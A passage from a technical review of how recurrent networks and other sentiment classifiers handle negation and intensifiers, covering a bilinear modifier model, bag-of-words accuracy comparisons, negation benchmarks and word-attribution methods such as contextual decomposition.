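Here $m_p$ is a direction in the hidden state, and $s_p$ is the modifier's strength, measured by how far it has pushed the state in that direction. The matrix $A_p$ describes how the network's response to every word changes per unit of push. The researchers call the model bilinear because the correction is proportional to both the push and the input word.

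They fitted $m_p$ and $A_p$ to the input Jacobians of the modifiers they had found. One term accounted for 83% of the variation in these matrices, two for 96% and three for 98%.

Multiplying by the readout weights and by a word $x$ gives the effect of that word on the readout:

$$w \cdot J_{inp}(h^*)\,x + \sum_{p=1}^{P} s_p\,(w \cdot A_p\, x)$$

The first part is one fixed number for each word, so it is a word valence map. It describes what each word does when the state is on the line, with no modifier in effect. It differs slightly from the 2019 input projection, which estimates a word's lasting effect rather than its immediate one.

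The second part adds $P$ more numbers for each word, which describe how the word responds to modifiers. With three terms, "good" has four numbers: its ordinary score, which is the only one in the word valence map, and three sensitivities. "Not" has three strengths, which shrink as the state returns to the line.

A one-term version with invented numbers can reproduce the toy language. In this version, "good" has a base score and a sensitivity of +1, and "bad" has −1 for both. If "extremely" has a strength of +1, "extremely good" scores 1 + 1 = +2 and "extremely bad" scores −1 − 1 = −2. If "not" has a strength of −2, "not good" scores 1 − 2 = −1 and "not bad" scores −1 + 2 = +1.

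In the Yelp network the strength fades gradually, whereas the toy "not" keeps its full strength for four words. Once the strength has fallen from −2 to −1, the correction exactly cancels the base score of "good". At the measured decay rates, that drop takes about 1.8 words for the first component and 3 for the second. After that, "good" would raise the readout again, though by less than usual. By this stricter measure, a negator's reach is much shorter than 6 or 10 words.

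The formula explains 98% of the variation in the matrix entries, but the researchers calculated this figure on the same modifiers they had used to fit the formula. The figure does not measure how many phrases or reviews the formula gets right. Strong modifiers contribute most of the variation, so the formula could be quite wrong about weak ones. It could also be wrong about an unusual pair, such as "never better", without changing the figure much.

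With only one term, every modifier would have the same barcode apart from its size and sign, so "not" would reverse the sentiment of exactly the words that "extremely" strengthens most. The network works roughly this way, since one term accounts for 83% of the variation. The second and third terms let different modifiers affect different words, as "zero" does with "stars".

The formula also doesn't specify how two modifiers combine, because the researchers fitted it to states after a single modifier. If the pushes added up, "very" would partly cancel "not", since the two lie on opposite sides of the plane. In the invented example, one step at the faster decay rate reduces the strength of "not" from −2 to about −1.4. Adding +1 for "very" leaves about −0.4, so "not very good" comes to about +0.6. But people rate positive words about as low after "not very" as after "not". To match these ratings,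 a network would have to do something more complicated than add the two pushes.

### Similar word scores, different responses to "not"

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo trained four recurrent network designs, including the GRU, and tested each on six phrases: "awesome" and "awful", each alone, after "extremely" and after "not". The modifiers changed the readouts of the GRU, the LSTM and the update gate RNN in similar ways. The vanilla RNN's readout for each adjective was nearly the same whether the adjective stood alone or followed "extremely" or "not".

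The researchers then repeated most of the analysis on the LSTM and got results much like the GRU's for the search for modifiers, the plane with negators and intensifiers on opposite sides, the return to the line and the barcodes. They report similar results for the update gate RNN, but they found no clear modifier subspace in the vanilla network.

The two-unit example uses only the bend in an ungated unit's response curve, so it supports their suspicion that the vanilla network failed because of its training rather than its design.

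Word scores alone would probably not have revealed the difference between the networks. In 2019, Maheswaranathan and colleagues found broadly similar input projections in all four designs. The two papers report the same Yelp accuracy for each design, so they probably describe the same trained networks. If so, the vanilla network that ignored "not" had word scores that seemed to fit the common pattern.

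This comparison has weaknesses. The vanilla network trained on Yelp had an unstable oscillation, and the 2019 paper refers to "another solution" for this design, so its dynamics differed from those of the gated networks in more than how it handled modifiers. The comparison also uses averages over groups of 100 words, which do not show that "awesome" or "delicious" had similar scores in each network.

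The bilinear formula supports the same conclusion without relying on the vanilla network. Two networks can have the same $J_{inp}(h^*)$ but different matrices $A_p$. Their word valence maps would be identical, because the map depends only on the formula's first term. Yet one network could reverse the valence of "good" after "not" while the other was unaffected by the negation. Even exact agreement between two maps is therefore no evidence that the networks handle modifiers alike.

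### Other tasks and newer recurrent designs

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo suggest that gated recurrent networks may share a universal mechanism for context. Their evidence comes from three gated designs trained on one collection of reviews. More recent research has mostly applied the tools to other tasks instead of repeating the experiments on modifiers. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* describes networks that sort users' requests by purpose. Their fixed points did not form the pattern known from sentiment analysis, and the number and type of fixed points depended on the network's size and whether it was an LSTM or a GRU. The line attractor, at least, seems specific to the task of adding up evidence.

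A similar division between word scores and context appears in GPT-2, an early transformer language model. Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, replaced activations in different layers to see how they affected the model's handling of sentiment. The first four layers encoded the polarity of words largely independently of context, and the model accounted for negation mainly in its last four. A transformer can therefore score a word first and correct the score in a later layer, whereas in the GRU the state left by "not" alters the effect of the next word as the network reads it.

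Ebrahimi and Memisevic (2025), in *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks*, built networks entirely out of products of the hidden state and the current word:

$$h_t = A_{x_t}\, h_{t-1}$$

Each word has its own matrix $A_x$, which transforms the previous state. They proved that such a network can imitate any finite-state machine, a device that moves between a fixed number of states according to its input. They also removed every term that a word adds regardless of the state, because they found that such terms made learning harder. In the formula for the Yelp GRU, the word valence map is that term. A purely bilinear network has no separate valence map, so a word has a score only relative to a particular hidden state, though the network could recreate a state-independent term by keeping one entry of its state constant.

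Ebrahimi and Memisevic place Mamba, a popular recent recurrent design, at the simplest end of their hierarchy. In Mamba, each word can rescale the entries of the state separately but cannot mix them, and the scaling factors are never negative. Ebrahimi and Memisevic conclude that such networks cannot track the state of a machine over sequences of arbitrary length. For example, they cannot track parity, which is whether a count is odd or even. Stacked negation poses the same problem if every "not" reverses the meaning, because the sign of "good" then depends on whether the number of negators is odd or even.

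Ordinary reviews rarely stack more than two negators, and a network that only rescales its entries can still handle a simple phrase like "not good". Suppose "not" puts +2 in one entry and −2 in another, which leaves the readout unchanged. "Good" then adds 1 elsewhere and erases the +2, for a total of −1. "Bad" instead subtracts 1 and erases the −2, for a total of +1. This scheme is fragile because a later "bad" would also erase the −2 left by "not good". Ebrahimi and Memisevic's theory concerns what such networks can compute over long sequences, and it does not predict how a trained Mamba model would score "not awesome".

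## How much of a network's accuracy word scores explain

The best argument for word valence maps is that a bag-of-words model, which cannot represent negation, classifies reviews almost as well as a recurrent network. If context adds only a percentage point or two of accuracy, word scores seem to account for nearly everything the network does.

### Bag-of-words models against recurrent networks

The table gives test accuracies from Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) and Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020). IMDB has two columns because the papers report different accuracies for it.

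| Model | Yelp | IMDB (2019) | IMDB (2020) | Stanford treebank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57% | 88.53% | 89.47% | 79.74% |
| Vanilla RNN | 92.96% | 87.08% | 89.55% | 78.09% |
| Update gate RNN | 95.67% | 87.96% | 89.43% | 77.74% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 86.86% | 89.63% | 80.25% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 86.93% | 91.59% | 80.09% |

On Yelp, the GRU beats the bag-of-words model by 2.27 points. Guessing would get about 50% of the reviews right, so the bag-of-words model gains 43.57 points over guessing and the GRU gains 45.84. Word scores alone therefore achieve 95% of the network's gain over guessing. On the Stanford treebank, the GRU leads by half a point, or about nine of the 1,821 test sentences, which could easily be chance. On IMDB in 2019, the bag-of-words model beat all four networks.

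The 2020 paper reverses the IMDB result, which had looked like the best evidence for word scores. Its LSTM is almost five points more accurate than the earlier one and beats the bag-of-words model by two points. Such a large change probably comes from better training. A recurrent network can in principle learn to add up word scores, so one that loses to a bag-of-words model may have overfitted its 25,000 training reviews. The earlier result therefore doesn't show that word order is useless. On Yelp, only the bag-of-words figure differs between the papers, rising from 93.37% to 93.57%.

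The Yelp gap also looks larger when measured in errors. The bag-of-words model misclassifies about 64 of every 1,000 reviews and the GRU about 42, so the GRU makes roughly a third fewer mistakes.

A more basic problem is that two models with similar accuracy can make different predictions. With two classes, they disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. Given their error rates, the bag-of-words model and the GRU disagree on at least 2.27% of Yelp reviews and could disagree on as many as 10.59%.

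In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) searched for surface patterns that correlate with a dataset's labels, then edited them out of the texts to see whether a model's predictions changed. On sentiment data, they found no pattern that their models relied on. Similarly, the accuracy of a bag-of-words model shows that individual words predict the labels, but not that a network uses those words the way the bag-of-words model does.

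### Scrambling the words

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo tested the networks more directly by shuffling the words of each Yelp test review, without retraining them on shuffled reviews. The bag-of-words model's accuracy could not change, because shuffling leaves the word counts the same. The vanilla network's accuracy hardly changed, which fits its failure to distinguish "not awesome" from "awesome". The gated networks' accuracy fell by about 4 points.

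The 4-point loss leaves the GRU at about 92%, slightly below the bag-of-words model. If shuffling only removed the benefit of word order, the GRU might fall only to about the bag-of-words level, a loss of 2.27 points. The extra loss is probably because shuffling also creates false context. For example, the "not" from "not bad" may land in front of "delicious", and the GRU then reverses a word that the reviewer meant as praise. The 4-point loss therefore probably overstates how much word order contributes to the network's accuracy on normal reviews.

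Word order matters more in single sentences. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, shuffled the words of treebank sentences that three transformer classifiers had labelled correctly. On average, 84% of the predictions stayed correct, where guessing would give 50%. Shuffling two-word chunks instead of single words left 88% correct, and shuffling three-word chunks left 91% correct. Cutting a sentence into pairs separates about half of all neighbouring words, so these figures understate how much of the useful order lies within short phrases.

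Pham and colleagues also estimated how much each word contributed to the prediction before and after shuffling. For sentiment and three other tasks, the contributions barely changed, which seems to support giving each word a fixed score. But they measured this only on sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly in all five shuffled versions. This excludes the sentences in which context was most likely to matter.

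The same kinds of classifier fell to 51%, roughly chance, when judging whether a shuffled sentence was grammatical. A classifier can therefore lose little accuracy from shuffling because the task is easy, not because it can't use word order. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) reports that some language tasks depend far more on word order than others.

### Adding modifiers to a bag of words

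Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also took a bag-of-words model and added the context effects they had found in the GRU, to see how much of the accuracy gap this would close.

Their simplest model of this kind has 400 modifiers. Each modifier $m$ has a strength $\alpha_m$ and a time constant $\tau_m$, both learned from the review labels. A word with the ordinary weight $\beta$ then contributes

$$\beta\left(1 + \sum_m \alpha_m\, e^{-k_m/\tau_m}\right)$$

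where the sum covers the modifiers that came earlier in the review, and $k_m$ is the number of words since modifier $m$. Suppose "good" has a weight of +1, and "not" has a strength of −2 and a time constant of 3. In "not good", the contribution of "good" is $1 - 2e^{-1/3}$, or about −0.43. In "not such a good", it is $1 - 2e^{-1}$, or about +0.26, because the negation has partly faded.

This model adds only 800 numbers to the bag of words, but each modifier scales every word by the same factor. A larger version lets words respond differently to modifiers by giving each word three extra weights, to match the three terms of the bilinear formula for the GRU. As printed, however, the equation multiplies all three extra weights by the same quantity, so they are equivalent to a single extra weight. Either the equation omits a detail or one extra weight per word is enough for the improvement.

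Other versions treat the beginning and end of a review as modifiers, with effects that fade towards the middle. The last column below shows how much of the gap between the bag-of-words model and the GRU each version closes on Yelp.

| Model | Accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57% | 0% |
| With beginning and end effects | 93.99% | 19% |
| With beginning and end effects and extra word weights | 94.37% | 35% |
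| With 400 modifiers | 94.76% | 52% |
| With 400 modifiers and extra word weights | 95.40% | 81% |
| With all of these | 95.63% | 91% |

For the full model, the calculation is

$$\frac{95.63 - 93.57}{95.84 - 93.57} = \frac{2.06}{2.27} \approx 0.91$$

Modifiers account for most of the improvement. Beginning and end effects with their own word weights add 0.80 points to the accuracy of a plain bag of words, but only 0.23 points to that of a model that already has modifiers and extra weights. These effects and modifiers therefore correct many of the same errors.

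These results support using word scores as the base of a fuller model. Adding 800 numbers to the word weights closes half the gap, so the weights must already be quite good. But the full model is no longer a word valence map. With a vocabulary of 90,000 words, it has about 540,000 parameters, six times as many as the bag of words. Some of the improvement may come simply from this extra flexibility. The published comparison can't rule that out because it didn't test 400 arbitrary words as modifiers.

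The 91% is the share of an accuracy gap that the full model closes, not the share of the GRU's use of context that it explains, and it changes with the network chosen for comparison. The full model is more accurate than the Yelp LSTM, so the same calculation would give 139% of that network's advantage. On IMDB, the full model reaches 90.75% accuracy, which beats three of the four networks in the 2020 paper but closes only 60% of the gap to the LSTM.

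### Why average accuracy hides mistakes with negation

Long reviews tend to contain several statements of the same opinion. Suppose a review contains seven positive words, one negative word and the phrase "not bad", and each should move the total score by 1. Scoring the phrase correctly, as positive, gives 7 − 1 + 1 = +7. Scoring it as negative gives +5, which still predicts a positive review. A model could therefore score every "not bad" on Yelp as negative and lose little accuracy.

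Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022), in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, measured how often negation decides a sentence's label. They examined the 263 sentences with a negation in the treebank's development set and called a negation important if removing it would change the correct label. For example, the "not" in "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie" is important, but the "un-" in "unrelenting wretchedness" is unimportant because the sentence would be negative without it. They found that 63% of the negations were unimportant. Separate words such as "not" and "never" were important more often (42%) than prefixes and suffixes (23%).

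About 97 of the 872 sentences in the development set therefore had an important negation. A model that got all 97 wrong and everything else right would still be 89% accurate. Negation probably decides the sentiment of an even smaller share of whole Yelp reviews.

Hossain and colleagues then tested RoBERTa, a transformer trained on the same task. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and here gives the two classes equal weight. RoBERTa scored 0.94 on sentences without negation and 0.93 on sentences with it. Among the sentences with negation, it scored 0.95 when the negation was unimportant and 0.86 when it was important, so the 0.93 for the whole group reflects little of the difficulty that important negations cause.

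Word scores may also do well because reviewers negate positive words more often than negative ones. *On Positivity Bias in Negative Reviews* (2021) lists six sentences with negations from negative reviews of scientific papers, and most of the negations apply to positive words, as in "not satisfactory". If restaurant customers write the same way, a fixed negative weight for "not" will usually push the total in the right direction. But six sentences are very little evidence, and customers may not write like academic referees.

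Average accuracy therefore depends heavily on how often context determines a review's sentiment. It is a much weaker measure of whether a model handles context correctly in those reviews.

### Sentences that classifiers get wrong

In *Sentiment analysis is not solved!*, Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019) trained four classifiers on six collections of sentences to study the difficult cases. The classifiers were a bag-of-words model, a bidirectional LSTM, and two, ELMo and BERT, that used language models pretrained on large amounts of text. The researchers collected the test sentences that all four misclassified, removed those with wrong labels, and annotated the remaining 836 for features that might have caused the errors.

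Negation appeared in 97 of these sentences (12%), amplifiers such as "super" and "so" in 79 (9%), and reducers such as "kind of" in 13 (2%). Mixed sentiment (185 sentences) and idioms (132) were more common. These percentages are shares of the errors, not error rates, because the counts exclude sentences with negation that the classifiers got right. The collection also leaves out every sentence that the bag-of-words model got wrong and another classifier got right. Using context would have helped with those sentences, so the collection can't show how much context contributes.

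Barnes and colleagues also compared correctly classified and misclassified sentences that contained a negation. The negation did not apply to the words that expressed the sentiment in 80% of the correctly classified sentences, compared with 25% of the misclassified ones. They concluded that classifiers learn to ignore most negations, which usually works. The distance between the negator and the sentiment word did not seem to cause the errors, because it averaged 2.7 words in the misclassified sentences and 2.5 in the correctly classified ones.

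Labels for phrases helped. Barnes and colleagues trained BERT once on the treebank's 8,544 labelled sentences and once on 155,019 labelled phrases. On the ordinary five-class test, the phrase labels raised accuracy by only 2.1 points. The gains on the difficult sentences were much larger:

| Difficult sentences | Trained on sentences | Trained on phrases |
|---|---|---|
| All | 23.0% | 31.1% |
| With negation | 23.9% | 38.6% |
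| With amplifiers | 13.9% | 31.9% |
| With reducers | 7.7% | 23.1% |

The size of these gains is misleading. The collection includes 361 treebank sentences, chosen partly because the sentence-trained BERT had misclassified them. Its accuracy on them is zero by construction, so almost any change would have looked like an improvement. The gain for reducers is two sentences out of 13. The differences between categories are more informative. Accuracy on negation and amplifiers rose more than the average, while accuracy on irony fell slightly. This pattern suggests that phrase labels teach a model something about modifiers that sentence labels don't.

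### Simple tests of negation

Another approach is to write sentences that a competent model should classify easily. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList in *Beyond Accuracy*, a method for generating many such sentences from templates. They tested commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, along with BERT and RoBERTa models trained on the treebank. The table gives the percentage of sentences each system got wrong.

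| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated negative word, as in "The food is not poor" | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| Negation at the end, as in "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| Negated positive word, with neutral text in between | 98.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 74.0% | 30.2% |

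BERT was 91.5% accurate on the treebank sentences that contained a negation, but it failed most of the sentences in two of these tests. The test templates put all the sentiment in one negated phrase, so a model cannot predict the sentiment correctly from the other words.

The tests also require a recurrent network to handle different word orders. In the Yelp GRU, a modifier changes how the network processes later words, which could help it handle "not poor". In the sentence about the plane, "wasn't" comes after the network has already added "awful" to its total. A network could pass the first test and fail the second even if it has no trouble with phrases like "not bad".

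An edited review may also fail to test whether a model uses context. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) presents 488 IMDB test reviews with small changes that reverse the correct label. One edit changes "extremely tolerant" to "extremely amused" and "quite sick" to "quite happy". The modifiers stay the same and the sentiment words change, so a bag-of-words model could classify both versions correctly.

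### Newer models

The 2019 and 2020 results are now mainly of historical interest as measures of how accurate sentiment classifiers can be. In *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews*, Gosai, De and colleagues (2026) put accuracy on standard film-review benchmarks at about 82% for early bag-of-words models, 90–93% for recurrent and attention-based networks, and 97–98% for large language models. The 82% figure comes from a collection of only 2,000 reviews, and a bag-of-words model reaches 88% or 89% with the larger IMDB collection, so the rise from 82% does not measure the value of context.

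Negation still causes more errors than these averages suggest. In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to add negation to about 100 treebank sentences, and human annotators checked the results and labelled their sentiment. The edits included words such as "seldom" and double negatives as well as plain "not". The researchers then counted how often a model classified only one of a sentence's two versions correctly.

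This happened for 16.7% of the sentences with GPT-5 and 17.7% with DeepSeek R1. The rates for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 were also between 15.6% and 17.7%, while those for the older BERT, GPT-2 and T5 were between 20.8% and 25.0%. With so few sentences, the difference between the older and newer models could be chance, since the 95% interval for GPT-5 alone runs from about 10% to 25%. The contrast with other edits is much clearer. GPT-5's average over all 17 kinds of edit was 3.6%, and spelling changes did not affect its accuracy. Telling GPT-5 about the added negation made no difference.

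These percentages also count sentences that a model got wrong before the edit and right afterwards, so they are not error rates. The five newer models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

A model can process negation and still answer negated prompts wrongly. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) tested language models on prompts with and without negation, in a task other than sentiment analysis. Most models were nearly perfect without negation and much worse with it, but their internal activity still changed when a negation was present. Disabling components that supplied a shortcut answer raised Llama 3.1's accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to as much as 67.8%. Part of the model was processing the negation, but other parts overrode it before the output.

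## Scoring words and phrases inside a sentence

Accuracy on a test set doesn't show how a network handles "good" in a particular instance of "not good". Feature attribution can help by scoring each word in the sentence where it occurs, instead of giving it the same score everywhere. "Not" can then have one score before "good" and another before "bad". But most attribution methods still give each word in a sentence a single number, so they have to include the effect of "not" on "good" in the scores of individual words.

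### Four ways to score a word in its sentence

Gradient methods measure how much the readout would change if a word's input vector changed slightly. The squared length of the gradient is never negative, so it can't distinguish positive words from negative ones. Multiplying the gradient by the word's vector gives a signed score.

Leave-one-out replaces a word's vector with zeros and subtracts the new readout from the original one. The erasure scores of Li and colleagues are a version of this method. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a neutral baseline to the real input, then multiplies that average by the difference between the input and the baseline. The scores add up to the difference between the readouts for the input and the baseline.

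A small invented function shows what these methods do with "not good". Let $n$ and $g$ run from 0, when "not" or "good" is absent, to 1, when it is present:

$$s(n, g) = g - 2ng$$

"Good" alone scores +1, "not" alone scores 0, and "not good" scores −1, so the interaction is −2.

| Method | "not" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| Leave-one-out | −2 | −1 | −3 |
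| Integrated gradients | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Leave-one-out gives "good" a negative score because removing it raises the readout from −1 to 0. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, point out the same effect for "interesting" in "not interesting". The sum of −3 is too low because the method counts the whole interaction twice, once for each word. Integrated gradients assigns half of the interaction to each word, which cancels the +1 that "good" would have alone. Gradient times input matches leave-one-out here only because the function is linear in each word separately, and in a real network the two would usually differ.

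Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the network's output for one class backwards, layer by layer, dividing it among the units in proportion to their contributions. The LSTM's gates need a special rule because a gate multiplies a signal instead of adding to it. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) assigns all of the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. A word that reversed "good" only by changing a gate would therefore score zero.

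In practice, "not" receives a large score. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, averaged LRP scores over 213 phrases like "not good" that their treebank network classified as negative. As evidence for the negative class, the negator scored +2.5 and the positive word scored −1.4, so "good" still counted against a negative prediction. In phrases like "not very good", "not" scored +2.74, "very" −0.34 and "good" −2.00, so "very" also counted against the negative class.

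These signs match what an English speaker would expect, which makes the scores plausible but not necessarily faithful. In the 2017 examples, the valence of "not" varied with the word after it. It counted as evidence for the very negative class before "funny" or "good", and against that class before "horrible".

### Why "favorite" can get a negative score

*Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) gives an example from a Yelp review, "used to be my favorite". "Favorite" is a strongly positive word, with a bag-of-words weight in the 93rd percentile, but the gradient, leave-one-out and integrated gradients all scored it as neutral or highly negative in this phrase.

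A negative score can mean two different things. Suppose two networks give the following readouts, with a readout of zero for an empty text:

| Text | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| "favorite" | +2 | −1 |
| "used to be my" | 0 | 0 |
| "used to be my favorite" | −1 | −1 |
| Leave-one-out score for "favorite" | −1 | −1 |

Network A treats "favorite" as positive but reverses its effect after "used to be", whereas Network B has learned to treat the word as negative. A reader can't distinguish the networks from the score of −1 alone, because leave-one-out includes Network A's interaction of −3 in the score for "favorite".

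Integrated gradients has the same problem. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, write a word's score $\phi_i$ as

$$\phi_i = \Gamma_{i,i} + \sum_{j \neq i} \Gamma_{i,j}$$

where $\Gamma_{i,i}$ is the word's own effect and each $\Gamma_{i,j}$ is its interaction with another word. Many different combinations of these terms produce the same total.

The −1 correctly describes how the readout would change if "favorite" were missing, but not what "favorite" contributes before its context acts on it. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that a text generator's attribution scores have no interpretation until someone specifies what they should explain. The paper considers this question more settled for classification, but the "favorite" example suggests that classification has the problem too.

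### Splitting the hidden state

Murdoch and colleagues designed contextual decomposition to score a phrase separately from its surroundings. The method works on a trained LSTM without changing it. The researcher chooses a word or phrase, and at every step the method splits the hidden state into two parts:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t$$

Here $\beta_t$ is the contribution of the phrase alone, and $\gamma_t$ is everything that involves other words. The LSTM's memory $c_t$ gets the same kind of split. Both parts start at zero, and the difficulty lies in keeping them apart as the network updates its memory:

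$$c_t = f_t \cdot c_{t-1} + i_t \cdot u_t$$

The forget gate $f_t$ controls how much old memory to keep, and the input gate $i_t$ controls how much of the proposed new material $u_t$ to add.

Each gate passes a sum of several inputs through a curve, so its value doesn't divide neatly among them. To divide it, Murdoch and colleagues add the inputs one at a time, record how much each one changes the result, and average over the possible orderings. For two inputs to a tanh curve, the share of $y_1$ is

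$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)]$$

Suppose the phrase supplies $y_1 = 1$ and the context supplies $y_2 = -2$. Adding the phrase first changes the result by 0.76, and adding it second changes the result by 0.20, so its share is the average, 0.48. The context's share is −1.24. The two shares add up to $\tanh(-1)$, or about −0.76. This is the same Shapley calculation as before, applied inside the network instead of to the words of a text.

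Once every gate is a sum of shares, each product in the update becomes a sum of smaller products, called cross terms. Murdoch and colleagues assign a cross term to the phrase if it multiplies two phrase shares, or a phrase share and one of the network's constants. They assign the rest, which either involve the context or multiply two constants, to the remainder.

Take one entry of the memory, with invented shares:

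| | Phrase | Context | Constant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gate | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| New material | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |

The network adds 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 to this entry. This is the sum of the phrase's contribution, (0.2 + 0.5) × 0.9 = 0.63, and the remainder's, 0.16 − 0.63 = −0.47. The phrase can therefore have a large positive contribution even when the context cancels most of it.

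Contextual decomposition repeats these steps through the last word of the text. It then scores the phrase by multiplying the phrase's part of the final hidden state by the readout weights, $w \cdot \beta_T$. In "used to be my favorite", it scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative.

### Positive phrases in negative reviews

To test the method on more than a few examples, Murdoch and colleagues searched the treebank for reviews in which a phrase making up between one and two thirds of the text had the opposite sentiment to the whole review. In one review, the critic first praises the actress Robin Tunney, then complains that "it gets harder and harder to understand her choices".

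They used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to measure how well each method separated the positive phrases from the negative ones. The statistic is the largest difference, at any cut-off score, between the share of negative phrases below the cut-off and the share of positive phrases below it. A value of 1 means perfect separation.

| Method | Separation |
|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0.74 |
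| Gradient times input | 0.61 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.33 |

The statistic allows the cut-off to fall anywhere, so it doesn't measure whether the scores have the right sign. Integrated gradients gave 87% of the positive phrases a negative score and still reached 0.33. On Yelp, Murdoch and colleagues looked at phrases of up to five words that contained a subphrase of the opposite sentiment, such as "favorite" in the earlier example. Only contextual decomposition gave clearly different scores to positive and negative subphrases.

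Both tests favour methods that report what a phrase would mean by itself. Suppose the network gives less weight to the praise for Tunney once it processes "but". A method that faithfully measures the praise's effect on the prediction should give the praise a small score, and this test would count that against the method. Human raters and an $n$-gram model, which scores short word sequences, supplied the correct signs, so the tests don't establish that the phrases had those signs for the network.

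### A score for negation

Contextual decomposition can also score an interaction:

$$\text{negation score} = \text{CD}(\text{whole phrase}) - \text{CD}(\text{negated part}) - \text{CD}(\text{negator})$$

For "isn't very interesting", this is the score of the whole phrase minus the scores of "isn't" and "very interesting". It has the same form as the interaction between two words, but without the correction for an empty text, because a phrase with no words scores zero.

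Murdoch and colleagues calculated negation scores for treebank phrases of fewer than ten words. They separated phrases that the negation made positive, such as "isn't a bad film", from those that it made negative. The two groups' scores were clearly different and lay towards opposite ends of the range for all interactions in short phrases. Leave-one-out, the only other method compared that could produce such scores, gave scores for the two groups that overlapped around zero.

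This is good evidence that the LSTM had learned more than a fixed penalty for "not". A network that only subtracted a fixed amount at every negator would have no interaction in either group. However, the researchers published these results only as histograms, so it isn't clear how many individual phrases had the wrong sign. They also didn't compare negation scores with the change in the network's output, so it isn't clear how well the scores predict that change.

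### "Not bad" in two kinds of plot

Before phrase scores existed, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) looked for negation by plotting hidden states in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*. They trained networks with 60 hidden units on the treebank, including its labels for short phrases, and plotted each unit's value as a coloured bar. Adding "so much" or "incredibly" strengthened a few units. Negation reversed some units fairly consistently, but the pattern was less clear.

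Li and colleagues also arranged the states in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar states close together. "Not good" and "not nice" were among the negative words, and "not bad" was also nearer the negative words than the positive ones. They took this asymmetry as a sign that the network had learned a subtle feature of English instead of one fixed transformation for "not".

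Murdoch and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. The nearest neighbours of "not bad" in their analysis were "never dull", "n't drag" and "never fails". But they compared interactions, with the separate contributions of "not" and "bad" removed, whereas the earlier plots showed whole phrases. If "bad" contributes −1 and the interaction adds 0.8, the phrase stays slightly negative even though its interaction resembles that of "never dull". Human ratings also put negated negative words near neutral, so both findings could hold for the same network.

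The 2015 study also exposed a weakness of gradient scores. For the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", a plain recurrent network had large gradients only in the second clause. Yet it classified the whole sentence as very negative and the second clause alone as positive. The network must have used "hate", although the gradient score for that word was very low.

### Comparing scores with bag-of-words weights

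Murdoch and colleagues also tested scores for single words. They measured the correlation between each method's scores and the weights of a bag-of-words model trained on the same data:

| Method | Treebank | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.38 | 0.34 |

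Cell decomposition is an earlier method by Murdoch and Szlam. Murdoch and colleagues justify the comparison with a linear model by noting that people generally treat such a model's weights as a gold standard for interpretability when the model is accurate.

The bag-of-words weights are a gold standard for explaining the linear model, not the LSTM. Arras and colleagues call the comparison inadequate because the bag-of-words model ignores word order, which an LSTM can use. If an LSTM reverses the sentiment of "good" after "not", an accurate score for "good" in that phrase may differ sharply from its bag-of-words weight, which lowers the correlation, whereas scores copied from the weights would have a correlation of 1 without using the LSTM at all.

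Jin and colleagues repeated the comparison with their own LSTMs and added simple alternatives. They also measured the correlation between phrase scores and the treebank's human ratings.

| Method | Treebank words | Treebank phrases | Yelp words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Feeding the word or phrase alone | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
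| Leave-one-out, averaged over contexts from the corpus | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

Feeding the network a phrase by itself, which Murdoch and colleagues had not tried, beat contextual decomposition in all three columns. Averaging each word's effect over many contexts gave the highest correlation, 0.91. A bag-of-words weight also reflects a word's average association with the labels, so we would expect this result if the measure favors methods that ignore context.

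A task with known answers avoids the problem. Arras and colleagues trained LSTMs with a single hidden unit to read a sequence of numbers and either add two of them or subtract the second of the two from the first. These two numbers were in a different entry of the input vector from the rest. In the subtraction task, a good explanation should give the first number a score that has a correlation of +1 with its value, and the second a score with a correlation of −1.

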